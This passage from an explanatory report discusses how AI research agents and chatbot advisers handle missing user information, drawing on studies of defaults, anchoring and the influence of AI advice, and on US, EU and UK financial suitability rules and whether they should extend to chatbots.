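| | Tongyi | 2% | 18% | 80% | −40% |

"Unaware" was the most common response in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and missing information. GPT-5.4 asked more often than the other agents when everything was missing, but it asked in under 2% of cases when only the scope was missing. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered quality substantially, while removing preferences had less effect.

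The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user who checked the sources would have found nothing wrong, even though the reports answered a different question. When a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents also used fewer of the user's words in their searches and more terms that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, presumably because they were filling the gaps from their training.

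In three of the four conditions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses from agents that seemed unaware of any gap. This difference doesn't establish that stating assumptions makes answers worse, because the agents decided when to state one. Wen and colleagues suggest that they may have done so mainly when the question was hard to interpret. An agent may not notice a small gap because the intended meaning is still easy to guess.

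An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of the questions have mild gaps that lower answer quality by 10 points, and the other half have severe gaps that lower it by 40. Agents state an assumption in 5% of the mild cases and 25% of the severe ones, and stating it does not affect quality. Answers with a stated assumption then lose 35 points on average and the others about 23, because most of the answers with a stated assumption are severe cases. The actual comparison also pools agents and benchmarks that differ in how often assumptions appear.

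The experiment also had no user who could correct a wrong assumption. In ordinary use, if an agent states that it will cover patients who cough up blood, a user who asked about tonsillectomies can correct it immediately. Only the first report was scored, so a wrong assumption lost the same number of points whether or not the agent stated it. An agent that asked a question presumably scored badly too, since nobody replied.

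Stating assumptions could still do some harm. An agent that recognizes two possible meanings may divide its report between them. After Wen and colleagues replaced a species name with "a fungus", DR Tulu interpreted the question as covering two systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. To find out whether stating assumptions helps or hurts, researchers would have to make agents do so for a random half of the same questions, then let users reply.

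A user who discovers a wrong assumption only after reading a long report has to work out what was missing and start again. For tasks like this, the agent should state its main assumptions before it begins. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes a "frame card" that shows the intended task, its limits and the planned approach while the user can still change them.

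The same paper proposes an "assumption ledger" for longer work, which would record where each assumption came from, whether anyone disputes it and which conclusions depend on it. Nobody appears to have tested the idea in personal advice, but it suits long conversations about money. If the user says in March that they now expect stocks to return only 5%, the assistant could find every recommendation since January that assumed 7%.

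## How defaults and displayed numbers influence people

An assistant that displays a 7% return so that the user can correct it may also change what return the user thinks is reasonable. Research on defaults and anchoring helps explain how. A *default* is a value or option that applies unless someone says otherwise. *Anchoring* is the tendency of people to give numbers closer to one they have just seen.

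### Why people keep defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from 401(k) plans, the workplace pensions in which US employees invest part of their pay. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a company that began enrolling new employees automatically, with a preset contribution rate and fund. Participation rose, and many participants kept both presets, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), drawing on this study and later ones, reports that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new hires by more than 50 percentage points. About three-quarters of participants initially keep both the preset rate and the preset fund.

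Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three reasons:

- **Ease:** keeping the default takes no effort.
- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a recommendation.
- **Endowment:** people treat the default as something they already have, so a change feels like giving it up.

Some companies sent employees a postcard with a contribution rate and investments already filled in. To join the pension plan, employees only had to sign and return it, and participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. A reminder alone seems to do little. When one company's unenrolled employees received a survey about their pension saving, 3.3% of those who answered it joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer.

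Madrian and Shea's data include evidence that people can take a default as an endorsement. After the company began enrolling new hires automatically, existing employees moved their own investments towards the default fund, even though the new rule didn't apply to them. Ease can't explain this, because switching took effort. These employees didn't move towards the default contribution rate in the same way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people have a fair idea of how much they should save but know much less about funds, so they take the default fund as advice.

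Defaults also matter more when people have little time. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had little or no influence on people who had longer to decide.

### The dispute over how large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. The effect varied greatly, and was significantly positive in 46 cases, unclear in ten and significantly negative in two.

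Such averages can be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to get published, a problem called publication bias. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But they advise caution because the results vary too much for such checks to be reliable.

A larger dispute concerns nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*.

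| Nudges | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges about finance | 0.23 | 0.00 |

For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the plausible range after correction was 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues, reporting a corrected average slightly below zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

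Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies a great many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, or most nudges may do a little good while a few do a lot. The data can't show which explanation is right. In the two corrected models, the positive effects still average 0.26 and 0.44. This is a fair reply to the claim that nudges never work, but it doesn't help much in predicting the effect of a new nudge, since nobody knows beforehand whether that effect will be positive.

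*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) is a later and much broader review, covering 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06, and the effects again varied a lot.

The finding that automatic enrolment raises participation holds up fairly well despite this dispute, because the evidence includes company records showing increases of tens of percentage points. There are no such records for a pre-filled box in a chat window, so we can't assume that it will also move people by 27 points.

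### When a default serves people better than a forced choice

Carroll and colleagues studied forced choice, where employees have to say what they want instead of being given a default. Until November 1997, one large financial company required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. Only 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a phone line that employees could call if they wanted to enrol.

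Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher with the form than with the phone system. Employees hired under the phone system took about thirty months to reach the savings rates that the form had produced almost at once. The switch from paper to phone could explain part of the difference, but the company made the plan more attractive at the same time, which should have favoured the phone system.

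To work out which arrangement is best, Carroll and colleagues modelled an employee whose ideal savings rate differs from the default. In each period, changing the rate takes some effort, and the amount varies. The employee can make the change now or wait for a more convenient time, but loses something in every period spent at the wrong rate:

loss per period = constant × (ideal rate − default rate)²

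total expected loss = average effort of changing + loss per period × expected number of periods of delay

People who procrastinate give too much weight to effort today. The table applies the model to a person who procrastinates and one who doesn't. The effort of changing varies evenly between 0.25 and 1.75. The procrastinator gives future losses half the weight they deserve.

| Loss per period at the default | Total loss without procrastination | Total loss with procrastination | Total loss if forced to choose at once |
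|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A nearly right default is better for both people than forcing them to choose. The procrastinator does worst with a moderately wrong default, because it causes real losses but isn't bad enough to prompt action. If the default is terrible, even the procrastinator changes it immediately.

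A default in the middle therefore works best when people want similar things, since it is nearly right for most of them. Forced choice works best when people differ widely and tend to delay. If they procrastinate badly enough, forced choice is better even when they differ only a little. Between these cases, the best default can be at the edge of what people want. For example, a savings rate of zero is so wrong for people who want to save a lot that they change it quickly, while those who want to save very little can wait for a convenient moment to change it.

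The model assumes that people know better than whoever sets the default what suits them, and that the default doesn't change their minds about it. Carroll and colleagues say that neither assumption holds for choosing investments. They suggest making employees choose how much to save, but putting the money into a default fund unless the employees pick another.

### From enrolment to advice

This division also applies to the savings question. Users know when they will need their money, and the dates differ widely, so the assistant should usually ask for the date. A default makes sense for the expected return on stocks, which is the same for everyone in a given fund.

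People differ widely in risk tolerance, which favours making them choose, but many have no settled preference. Those people will still answer if forced to choose, and the assistant may then treat their guess as a firm instruction.

Some of the reasons people stick with pension defaults probably apply less in a chat. Automatic enrolment takes money from an employee's pay without any further action, whereas someone who accepts an assistant's assumption still has to buy the fund. They don't own it yet, so rejecting it shouldn't feel much like a loss. The sense that a default is a recommendation is probably stronger in a chat, because the user has asked for advice. Employees took a default fund as advice even when the company hadn't meant it that way.

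Forced choice is also harder to enforce in a chat than it was at the company. The company's form came in a packet with legally required paperwork, and the human resources department reminded people to return it. If an assistant refuses to continue without an answer, the user may leave.

An assistant can tailor its defaults, which employers rarely do, partly for legal reasons. It might assume a long investment horizon for a 30-year-old and a shorter one for someone about to retire. But many 30-year-olds are saving for a house, so a default based on age alone could still be badly wrong for them.

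### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number unrelated to the question. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The number influenced the estimates, with a median of 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65.

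Later research has repeatedly confirmed the effect. According to *Ok Google*, the Many Labs project replicated a version in which people saw either 100 or 50,000 and then estimated quantities such as the number of babies born each day in the United States. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations that remains large after correction for publication bias.

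Anchoring has little or no effect when people merely see an unrelated number in passing. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) describes how the more controversial claim that such numbers influence people failed to replicate. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies, finds a moderate effect on what people say they would pay for something, smaller than early studies reported. An assistant's forecast concerns the same quantity the user is thinking about, so it isn't a number seen in passing.

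Expertise and motivation don't seem to protect people from anchoring, according to the summary of earlier work in *Anchoring Revisited*. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 estimates and found no dependable way to measure how easily a given person is anchored, so an assistant can't pick out the vulnerable users.

Anchoring may help explain why the University of Minnesota employees in the previous section saved more after seeing larger example contributions, but they may also have taken the larger figure as a sign of what people normally save. The effect of the later retirement age is harder to explain. Assuming a later retirement age made the projected balances larger, but so did assuming a higher investment return, which had no detectable effect.

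Amounts can influence people even when nobody states them as numbers. In a 2004 study by Diliberti and colleagues, described by Replication Index, a cafeteria served larger portions on some days, and customers ate more on those days. The portion works like a pre-filled value, since people can leave some of the food but often don't.

### How far people follow AI estimates

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by asking for an estimate both before and after people see it:

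weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people with professional experience in pathology gave an AI system's estimates an average weight of 0.51. Someone who expected stocks to return 4% a year and gave the same weight to an assistant's forecast of 8% would revise their estimate to about 6%.

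The paper treats this as moderate anchoring, but moving halfway can be sensible because the average of two independent, equally accurate estimates is usually better than either one. Unlike the number on the wheel, a forecast from a good assistant contains information. The influence becomes a problem when people follow bad advice about as readily as good advice.

Some evidence suggests that people accept bad AI advice too readily. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Paying people for accuracy made them more likely to overrule the AI and improved their results, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people who received no advice.

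An AI's agreement can also stop people from thinking further. The 81 participants in *What's the Difference?* (2026) gave their own diagnosis for a set of symptoms, then heard an AI's. They changed their minds in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed, but in only 1.2% when it agreed. They also took an average of 2.7 seconds to decide when it agreed, compared with 6.0 when it disagreed. So if the user and the assistant make the same mistake, the user is very unlikely to catch it.

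But people don't always follow AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some didn't discuss it. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. The decision was mainly a value judgement and involved real money, and people may hold firmer views on such questions than on factual questions like the number of African countries in the UN. Participants who had a conversation also stated a preference beforehand, which could have made them less likely to change it.

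### What each response does to the user's own estimate

An assumption that the assistant doesn't show can still anchor the user through the recommendation. If an assistant recommends putting 60% of someone's savings in stocks, that person will probably judge other percentages against 60. They can reject the figure, but they can't see whether it came from an assumption about when they'll need the money, their debts or their attitude to risk. They may therefore make a small adjustment when the whole basis of the advice is wrong.

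Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, but the assumed value becomes a second anchor, alongside the advice itself. Suppose a user expects to need their money in two years and the assistant has assumed ten. A user with a definite plan, such as buying a house, should still answer two, but one with only a vague idea might settle on five or six and believe that was their own estimate all along.

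The options in a clarifying question can also influence what people consider normal. "Within 5 years, 5 to 15 years, or longer" makes ten years look normal, while "within 1 year, 1 to 3 years, or longer" makes it look distant. Pre-filling an answer adds to this influence because people tend to keep defaults, and the harm depends on which answer the designer fills in.

In the savings example, a question about timing was worth 24 points if everyone answered correctly. If the assistant fills in "I won't need this money soon" and a quarter of those who do need it soon accept that by mistake, the value falls to 18. If it fills in "I may need this money soon" and a quarter of the long-term savers accept that, the value falls to 17. The cautious default does slightly worse on average, but its mistakes leave long-term savers in a savings account, while the other default's mistakes expose people to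 a crash just before they need to pay a bill. Leaving the answer blank avoids both kinds of mistake but takes a little more effort.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the assistant to ask for the user's answer before showing a number, since the number can't influence an answer already given. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) entered their own estimate on a slider with no preset value before they saw an AI's estimate. The experiment didn't compare this with a pre-filled slider, so it didn't measure how much this precaution helps. The pathology results show that people may still change their answers a lot once they see the AI's number, but the assistant then has both answers and can ask about the difference.

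This order suits facts, plans and preferences, but not market forecasts, which the assistant should supply itself.

If the assistant must show a number before the user answers, it should probably explain the background first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with 289 people, who all saw an anchor and some background information before giving an estimate. A score of 0 means the estimate equals the anchor, and 1 means it is as far from the anchor as the true value is. Scores averaged 0.51 for people who saw the anchor first and 0.68 for those who read the background first. In the loan example, the assistant would explain what the decision depends on before giving the 7% forecast. The drawback is that users may stop reading before they reach the number.

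None of these experiments tested ranges. Unlike a single figure, a range such as "4% to 9% a year" shows that the forecast is uncertain. But users may take the midpoint as the real estimate, and someone who wants to invest may remember only the 9%. An assistant that has a best estimate might as well state it alongside the range.

Offering several starting values has similar limits for any one user, but it lets a developer measure anchoring. The developer could randomly show users either a five-year or a fifteen-year horizon and compare their replies. If the five-year group answered eight years on average and the fifteen-year group thirteen, half of the ten-year difference between the starting values would have carried over into the answers, and the developer would have good reason to leave the box blank. The experiment should use harmless questions or correct the starting value before giving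 advice, since otherwise some users would get worse advice.

Explaining where a number came from is easy but doesn't remove its influence. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see that their number came from a wheel, and it still affected them. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarizes research on nudges generally, in which telling people about the nudge didn't change how susceptible they were to it, but whether they already wanted the nudged option did. An explanation may still correct the mistaken impression that the assistant endorses the number. For example, "I've used ten years because you didn't give a date" makes it clear that ten years isn't a recommendation and that the assistant is waiting for a date.

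## What financial suitability rules require

A chatbot whose user gives no date can assume ten years and say so, but FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokers, tells them that they "cannot make assumptions" about facts a client declines to give. Its guidance explains a rule on *suitability*, the legal requirement that financial advice fit the client's circumstances and aims. US and European suitability rules cover which questions an adviser must ask, how carefully to check the answers, and when to refuse to advise.

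### What US brokers and advisers must ask

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* lists what a broker should find out before recommending an investment:

- age
- other investments
- financial situation and needs
- tax status
- investment objectives
- investment experience
- time horizon
- liquidity needs
- risk tolerance
- anything else the client mentions in connection with the recommendation

The broker must make a reasonable effort to learn and consider all of these, and asking the client is usually enough. To leave one out, the broker must have a good reason to think it irrelevant and must record that reason in specific terms. FINRA's examples are age, when the client is an organization, and liquidity needs, when the broker will recommend only investments that are easy to sell.

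This resembles the value-of-information rule, except that a broker has to justify leaving a question out, whereas the systems in earlier sections ask one only if asking is justified.

Since June 2020, a stricter rule from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has replaced FINRA's rule for most recommendations that brokers make to individuals. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* repeats FINRA's list of client facts almost word for word. It also requires the recommendation to be in the client's best interest and forbids brokers to put their own interests first.

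Investment advisers, whose business is giving advice rather than carrying out trades, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must serve the client's interests. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) says this requires a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, financial sophistication, experience and goals. How much to ask depends on the service. For a full financial plan, the adviser generally needs to know about the client's income, investments, debts, marital status, taxes and insurance.

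Advisers with a continuing relationship generally have to keep this information current, for example by asking again after a client retires or divorces. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* adds that advisers and brokers need good grounds to believe their information isn't materially outdated. An assistant that relied on an old memory note about someone's investment plans would have trouble meeting that standard.

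### What European firms must ask

The main EU law on investment services is a directive called MiFID II. Its Article 25, as ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, publishes it, requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to collect information on three subjects:

- the client's knowledge and experience of the type of investment
- their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses
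- their objectives, including their risk tolerance

EU law treats risk capacity and risk tolerance as separate parameters. FINRA's guidance combines them by describing risk tolerance as the client's "ability and willingness" to lose money, which makes it easier for a broker to ask about one and forget the other.

A more detailed EU regulation explains what firms should do with the information. Britain copied it into its own law when it left the EU, and the British text, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, sets three tests. The investment must fit the client's objectives and risk tolerance, the client must be able to afford the losses, and the client must have enough experience to understand the risks.

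Before the client buys, the firm must also explain in writing how the advice meets the client's preferences, objectives and other characteristics. This statement works like a list of assumptions that the client can still correct. For remote sales, the firm may provide the statement just after the purchase, but only if the client has agreed to that and could have delayed the purchase to read it first.

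The rules also cover a value judgement about how much clients care about the environmental and social effects of their investments. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) tell firms to ask neutrally whether the client has such preferences, then what kind, and what minimum share of the money they should apply to. If a client says yes but gives no details, the firm can assume suitable criteria, provided it explains them and records that the client didn't specify any.

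### How firms check the answers

US and EU rules both let a firm rely on what clients say unless the firm has reason to doubt it. FINRA's examples of such reasons are questions that confused or misled the client, clear signs that the client's mental capacity has declined, and other "red flags" suggesting the information is wrong. If a client chooses objectives that seem to conflict, the firm should find out what the client means.

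ESMA is more demanding and tells firms not to rely unduly on clients' assessments of themselves. It suggests replacing several common questions.

| Instead of asking whether the client… | The firm should… |
|---|---|
| understands risk and diversification | present practical examples, such as good and bad scenarios |
| feels experienced enough | ask which products they know, and how often and how recently they have traded them |
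| has enough money to invest | ask about regular income and outstanding loans |
| feels comfortable with risk | ask how large a loss they would accept over a given period |

The questions about trading and income replace an opinion with facts that someone could check. The last change helps less. It makes the client's answer more precise, but the answer may be no more stable because the client still has to imagine the loss.

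ESMA also tells firms to look for contradictions in a client's answers, such as little experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, and to contact the client about any that matter. These checks won't catch most of the noise that Bakshi and colleagues measured in risk answers, because a client who picks the neighbouring answer on another day rarely contradicts anything else on the form.

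Some of ESMA's advice on questionnaires matches the research on how questions influence answers. ESMA says firms should use a layout that doesn't steer people, think about the order of the questions, and avoid grouping many items into a single question. It also says questionnaires generally shouldn't let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances, which is a stricter position than most chatbot designers would take.

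Firms can pre-fill a client's answers about experience from past trades, but only if the information is objective and reliable and the client can review and correct each answer. Because people often keep defaults, the reliability requirement probably protects clients more than the chance to make corrections.

Some wrong answers come from the firm's incentives. A salesperson might encourage a client to claim a higher risk tolerance so that a product counts as suitable. ESMA suggests that firms check for client profiles that changed very often, or only days before a recommended purchase.

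### When the client won't answer

FINRA, the SEC's staff and the EU treat a missing answer differently:

- **FINRA** forbids brokers to assume the missing fact but lets them make a recommendation if they know enough about the client without it.
- **The SEC's staff** say that a firm without sufficient information should generally decline to advise until it gets it.
- **The EU** bans a recommendation outright if the firm hasn't obtained the necessary information.

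Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces ESMA's response to a question about clients who won't fully disclose their finances. In it, ESMA repeats the ban and says firms must collect all the necessary information. What counts as necessary varies under ESMA's guidelines. Firms can ask fewer questions when a client wants advice on investing a small part of their money than when they want advice on all of it. Firms should ask more when the investment is complex or risky, or when the client is vulnerable or investing for the first time. If the investment is hard to sell, the firm must ask how long the client is prepared to hold it.

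Such a ban lowers clients' average score most when the firm could have guessed the missing answer fairly safely. In the savings example, suppose a client refuses to say when they will need their money, so the firm gives no advice and the client leaves the money in a savings account. With a 30% chance that the client needs it soon, the account is worth 66 points on average and a stock fund 70. The ban then lowers the average by only 4 points, and it protects the three in ten clients who would have scored 0 with the fund. If the chance is 10%, the account is worth 62 points and the fund 90, so the ban lowers the average by 28.

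In this example, the ban leads to the savings account, as minimax regret does. The ban also gives clients a reason to answer, since they get nothing if they don't. An assistant that always gives its best guess can't motivate users in that way.

### Fewer questions for simpler services

Asking everyone everything would make even a simple purchase tedious, so MiFID II has three levels of questioning.

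| Service | What the firm asks about | What happens without enough information |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or portfolio management | Knowledge and experience, finances, and objectives | The firm can't make a recommendation |
| Other services, such as carrying out a client's order for a complex product | Knowledge and experience only | The firm warns the client, who may still be able to go ahead |
| Execution-only orders for simple products | Nothing | The firm has already warned the client that it makes no check |

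The middle level, the appropriateness test, checks whether the client can understand the product's risks (ESMA, 2019). It doesn't cover whether they can afford to lose the money or when they will need it. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm warns the client, using standard text if it chooses. It also records whether the client wanted to continue anyway and whether the firm agreed.

Execution-only service is exempt from this test only when the client takes the initiative and the product is simple. Shares and bonds traded on regulated markets usually qualify, as do ordinary investment funds. For products that the directive doesn't name, the criteria include frequent chances to sell at a public price, no possible loss beyond the amount paid, and no exit charges that would make selling impractical. These criteria favour decisions that the client can undo. As discussed in earlier sections,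 those are the decisions where an adviser can most safely skip a question.

The questions a firm must ask match the stakes only roughly, because they depend on the type of service and product rather than the amount of money. Someone who makes the decision alone can legally put their life savings into a single company's shares without answering any questions about their finances. But someone who asks a firm whether to invest $500 in a diversified fund is asking for advice, and has to go through some version of the full assessment.

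Chatbot requests vary in the same way. "How do I place an order for this fund?" resembles an execution-only request, while "Which fund should I buy?" is a request for advice. A user can move from one to the other within a few messages.

### Automated questionnaires

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend or manage investments, usually based on an online questionnaire. The EU rules are just as strict for them. The firm providing the service is responsible for the suitability assessment, and using an electronic system doesn't reduce that responsibility.

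ESMA asks firms to tell clients of robo-advisers several things that a human adviser could explain in conversation:

- how far people are involved in the service, and how to reach one
- that the client's answers directly affect the recommendation
- whether the questionnaire is the only source of information or the firm also uses the client's other accounts
- how and when the firm will update the information

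Firms should also consider whether the questions collect enough information, whether pop-up examples would make them clearer, and what to do when answers conflict. The website could alert the client and suggest reviewing the answers, or refer the case to an employee. ESMA warns that people may overestimate their knowledge more when they deal only with a machine. SEC staff guidance for US robo-advisers in 2017 raised many of the same points about clear questions and conflicting answers.

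SMSG, the stakeholder group that advises ESMA, accepted in its *Advice to ESMA* (2017) that a detailed picture of an investor usually requires many questions. But it warned that clients could turn against the process if some questions seemed irrelevant to them.

Good questions don't guarantee consistent advice either. According to Bakshi and colleagues, earlier research found that robo-advisers turned short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways. Suitability rules mostly regulate how a firm reaches its advice, so competent firms can still recommend different portfolios for the same client, as human advisers do.

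### Showing assumptions instead of asking

US rules let brokers avoid asking customers some questions by giving more general information. FINRA's suitability rule doesn't cover general information, such as how stocks and cash have performed or how inflation affects savings, as long as the broker doesn't recommend a particular security. It also exempts asset allocation models, which suggest how to divide money among stocks, bonds and cash, if the model rests on generally accepted investment theory and the broker discloses all the important facts and assumptions that could affect how a reasonable investor judges it.

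A broker has to learn about the client before recommending a particular fund, but has to show the assumptions when presenting a general model. Whether to ask or show therefore depends on how specific the advice is.

Some of these models also come under FINRA's Rule 2214, on investment analysis tools. These are interactive tools that estimate how likely various investment outcomes are. The rule requires the firm to:

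- describe the tool's method, including its limitations and key assumptions
- explain that results may vary with each use and over time
- say which investments the tool considers and whether it favours any of them
- state that the projections are hypothetical and don't guarantee future results

A tool that compared investing with repaying a loan would have to disclose that it assumed a 7% return. The rule doesn't require it to add that the advice changes if the return is below 6%, which is more useful to most people. A firm could satisfy the rule with a complete list of assumptions that few clients know how to use.

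### Targeted support in the UK

Many people want more than general information but can't afford, or don't want, a full assessment. About 9% of UK adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to the Financial Lives survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. To help some of the people who don't get this advice, the UK has created targeted support, a category between general guidance and individual advice. The FCA published the final rules in December 2025, with a start date of 6 April 2026.

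Under these rules, an authorised firm makes suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. It does much of the work before it meets the customer:

1. The firm identifies a situation in which people may need help, such as holding a lot of cash and no investments.
2. It defines a group in that situation. For example, members might have no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money soon.
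3. It prepares a suggestion that it reasonably expects to leave people in the group better off.
4. It checks that a customer belongs to the group, makes the suggestion, and explains that this isn't advice based on all their circumstances.

This works like a conditional answer, except that the firm, not the customer, checks the conditions. The person with spare savings might have to answer only a few questions about debts, emergency savings and timing, rather than provide a complete financial history.

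If the firm defines the group broadly, it needs to ask few questions, but the group will include more people whom the suggestion doesn't fit. If the firm in the savings example left timing out of its definition, it would make the same assumption as a chatbot that recommends stocks to everyone. The suggestion fits a narrow group better, but the firm has to ask more questions to find out who belongs to it. Groups also don't account for unusual wishes, so someone who wants to leave all their savings to charity would get the same suggestion as everyone else in their group.

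### What happens to the answers

Collecting information about clients doesn't ensure that advisers use it. *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied the portfolios of Canadian households with financial advisers. The country's rules required the advisers to record facts such as each client's risk tolerance, investment horizon and financial knowledge.

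Together, the clients' characteristics explained only about 12% of the differences in the share of their portfolios held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%. Advisers' own holdings strongly predicted their clients' holdings. Clients paid about 2.5% of their investments a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than lifecycle funds, which reduce risk automatically as the investor ages, would have cost.

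A client's characteristics might explain little about their portfolio because the records left out something important, or because people choose advisers who share their outlook. To address this, the researchers also compared the same clients under different advisers, and the adviser still mattered. The weak link between characteristics and portfolios doesn't prove that any one portfolio was unsuitable, since a range of portfolios can suit the same person. But it is hard to see why the choice among them should depend so much on what the adviser owns.

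Human advisers made little use of what clients told them, but language models seem to have a different fault. Ross and Lo found that models tend to rely heavily on one answer. Bakshi and colleagues cite research by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advice did.

A regulator that checked only whether an adviser asked the required questions would miss both faults. To find them, it would have to change one fact about a client at a time and see whether the advice changes. This is difficult with human advisers, who remember the client and know they are being tested, but much easier with a chatbot, which can advise the same client thousands of times.

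### How far the rules reach chatbots

Most suitability rules apply to particular kinds of business. FINRA's rule binds its member firms and their staff, and MiFID II binds investment firms. As of August 2026, Regulation Best Interest covered brokers, dealers and the people who work for them. A company that offers a general chatbot is usually none of these, so those rules don't require the chatbot to ask when a user will need their money.

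ESMA warned investors in March 2025 that publicly available AI tools are generally not authorised or supervised as financial advisers. But a regulated firm that uses AI to advise its clients still has all its usual duties. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in investment services applies this even to tools such as ChatGPT that employees use without their managers' approval.

The US law on investment advisers is harder to apply. It covers people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and it doesn't specify how they deliver the advice. But in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover the publisher of a genuine investment newsletter whose advice wasn't tailored to individual readers. The SEC's 2019 interpretation doesn't address advice that isn't presented as meeting the needs of specific individuals.

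An article about stock funds is clearly impersonal in this sense. A paid assistant that asks about a user's debts, income and plans and then names a fund looks much more like an adviser. It is hard to say where between these cases a chatbot would start giving regulated advice.

*Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conversation can move gradually from general information to investment advice. A user might ask what an exchange-traded fund is and, after a few follow-up questions, receive personal guidance, although no single message looks like a recommendation. The researchers, who work for the asset manager BlackRock, generated artificial conversations and had language models judge whether each contained investment advice. The models had more trouble when the advice was spread across a conversation than when it built up steadily to a recommendation. Showing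 them examples didn't remove the difficulty. Another language model, not lawyers, labeled the conversations, so the test can't show how a court would classify them.

Asking about the user makes advice more personal, and personal advice triggers legal duties. A company that wants to avoid those duties therefore has an incentive to make its chatbot ask fewer questions and answer in general terms, even when one question would spare the user a serious mistake. It could also keep giving personal advice and add a disclaimer. FINRA doesn't let its members disclaim their suitability duties, but that rule doesn't protect people who use an unregulated assistant.

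### Whether to extend the rules

One argument for extending suitability rules to chatbots is that someone who puts their house deposit into stocks loses the same amount if prices fall, whether a broker or a chatbot suggested it. Another is that asking one more question costs a chatbot's provider almost nothing, unlike an extra hour of an adviser's time. Chatbot conversations also leave a record, so a regulator could check what the chatbot asked.

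Opponents of applying these rules in full to chatbots can reply that people often have no alternative to imperfect advice. Human advisers mostly serve clients who can afford them. If chatbots had to refuse whenever a fact was missing, many people with small savings would lose the kind of mostly sound advice that Choukhmane and colleagues found in their simulation. A long questionnaire could have a similar effect if users gave up halfway.

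Much of Regulation Best Interest also deals with conflicts of interest, because brokers often earn money when a client buys. This conflict may be weaker or absent for an AI assistant whose maker earns nothing from the user's choice. If the maker took commissions or sold advertising to investment fund companies, the conflict would grow, and regulators could reasonably treat the assistant more like a broker.

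Existing law has different requirements for a general model, a suggestion for a group and a personal recommendation, and chatbots could follow the same pattern. An assistant that suggests how to divide savings between stocks and cash could state the assumptions its answer depends on. When recommending a particular product, it could ask about the user's debts, when they will need the money and their ability to bear losses. For an annuity or another purchase that is hard to undo, it could decline to name a product until the user has answered.

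Such a scheme would need a better trigger than the one in current US law. If duties depended on how personal the conversation had become, companies would still gain by not asking users about their circumstances. If duties depended on what the assistant recommended, a chatbot would break the rule by naming an annuity without first asking about the user's health and heirs.

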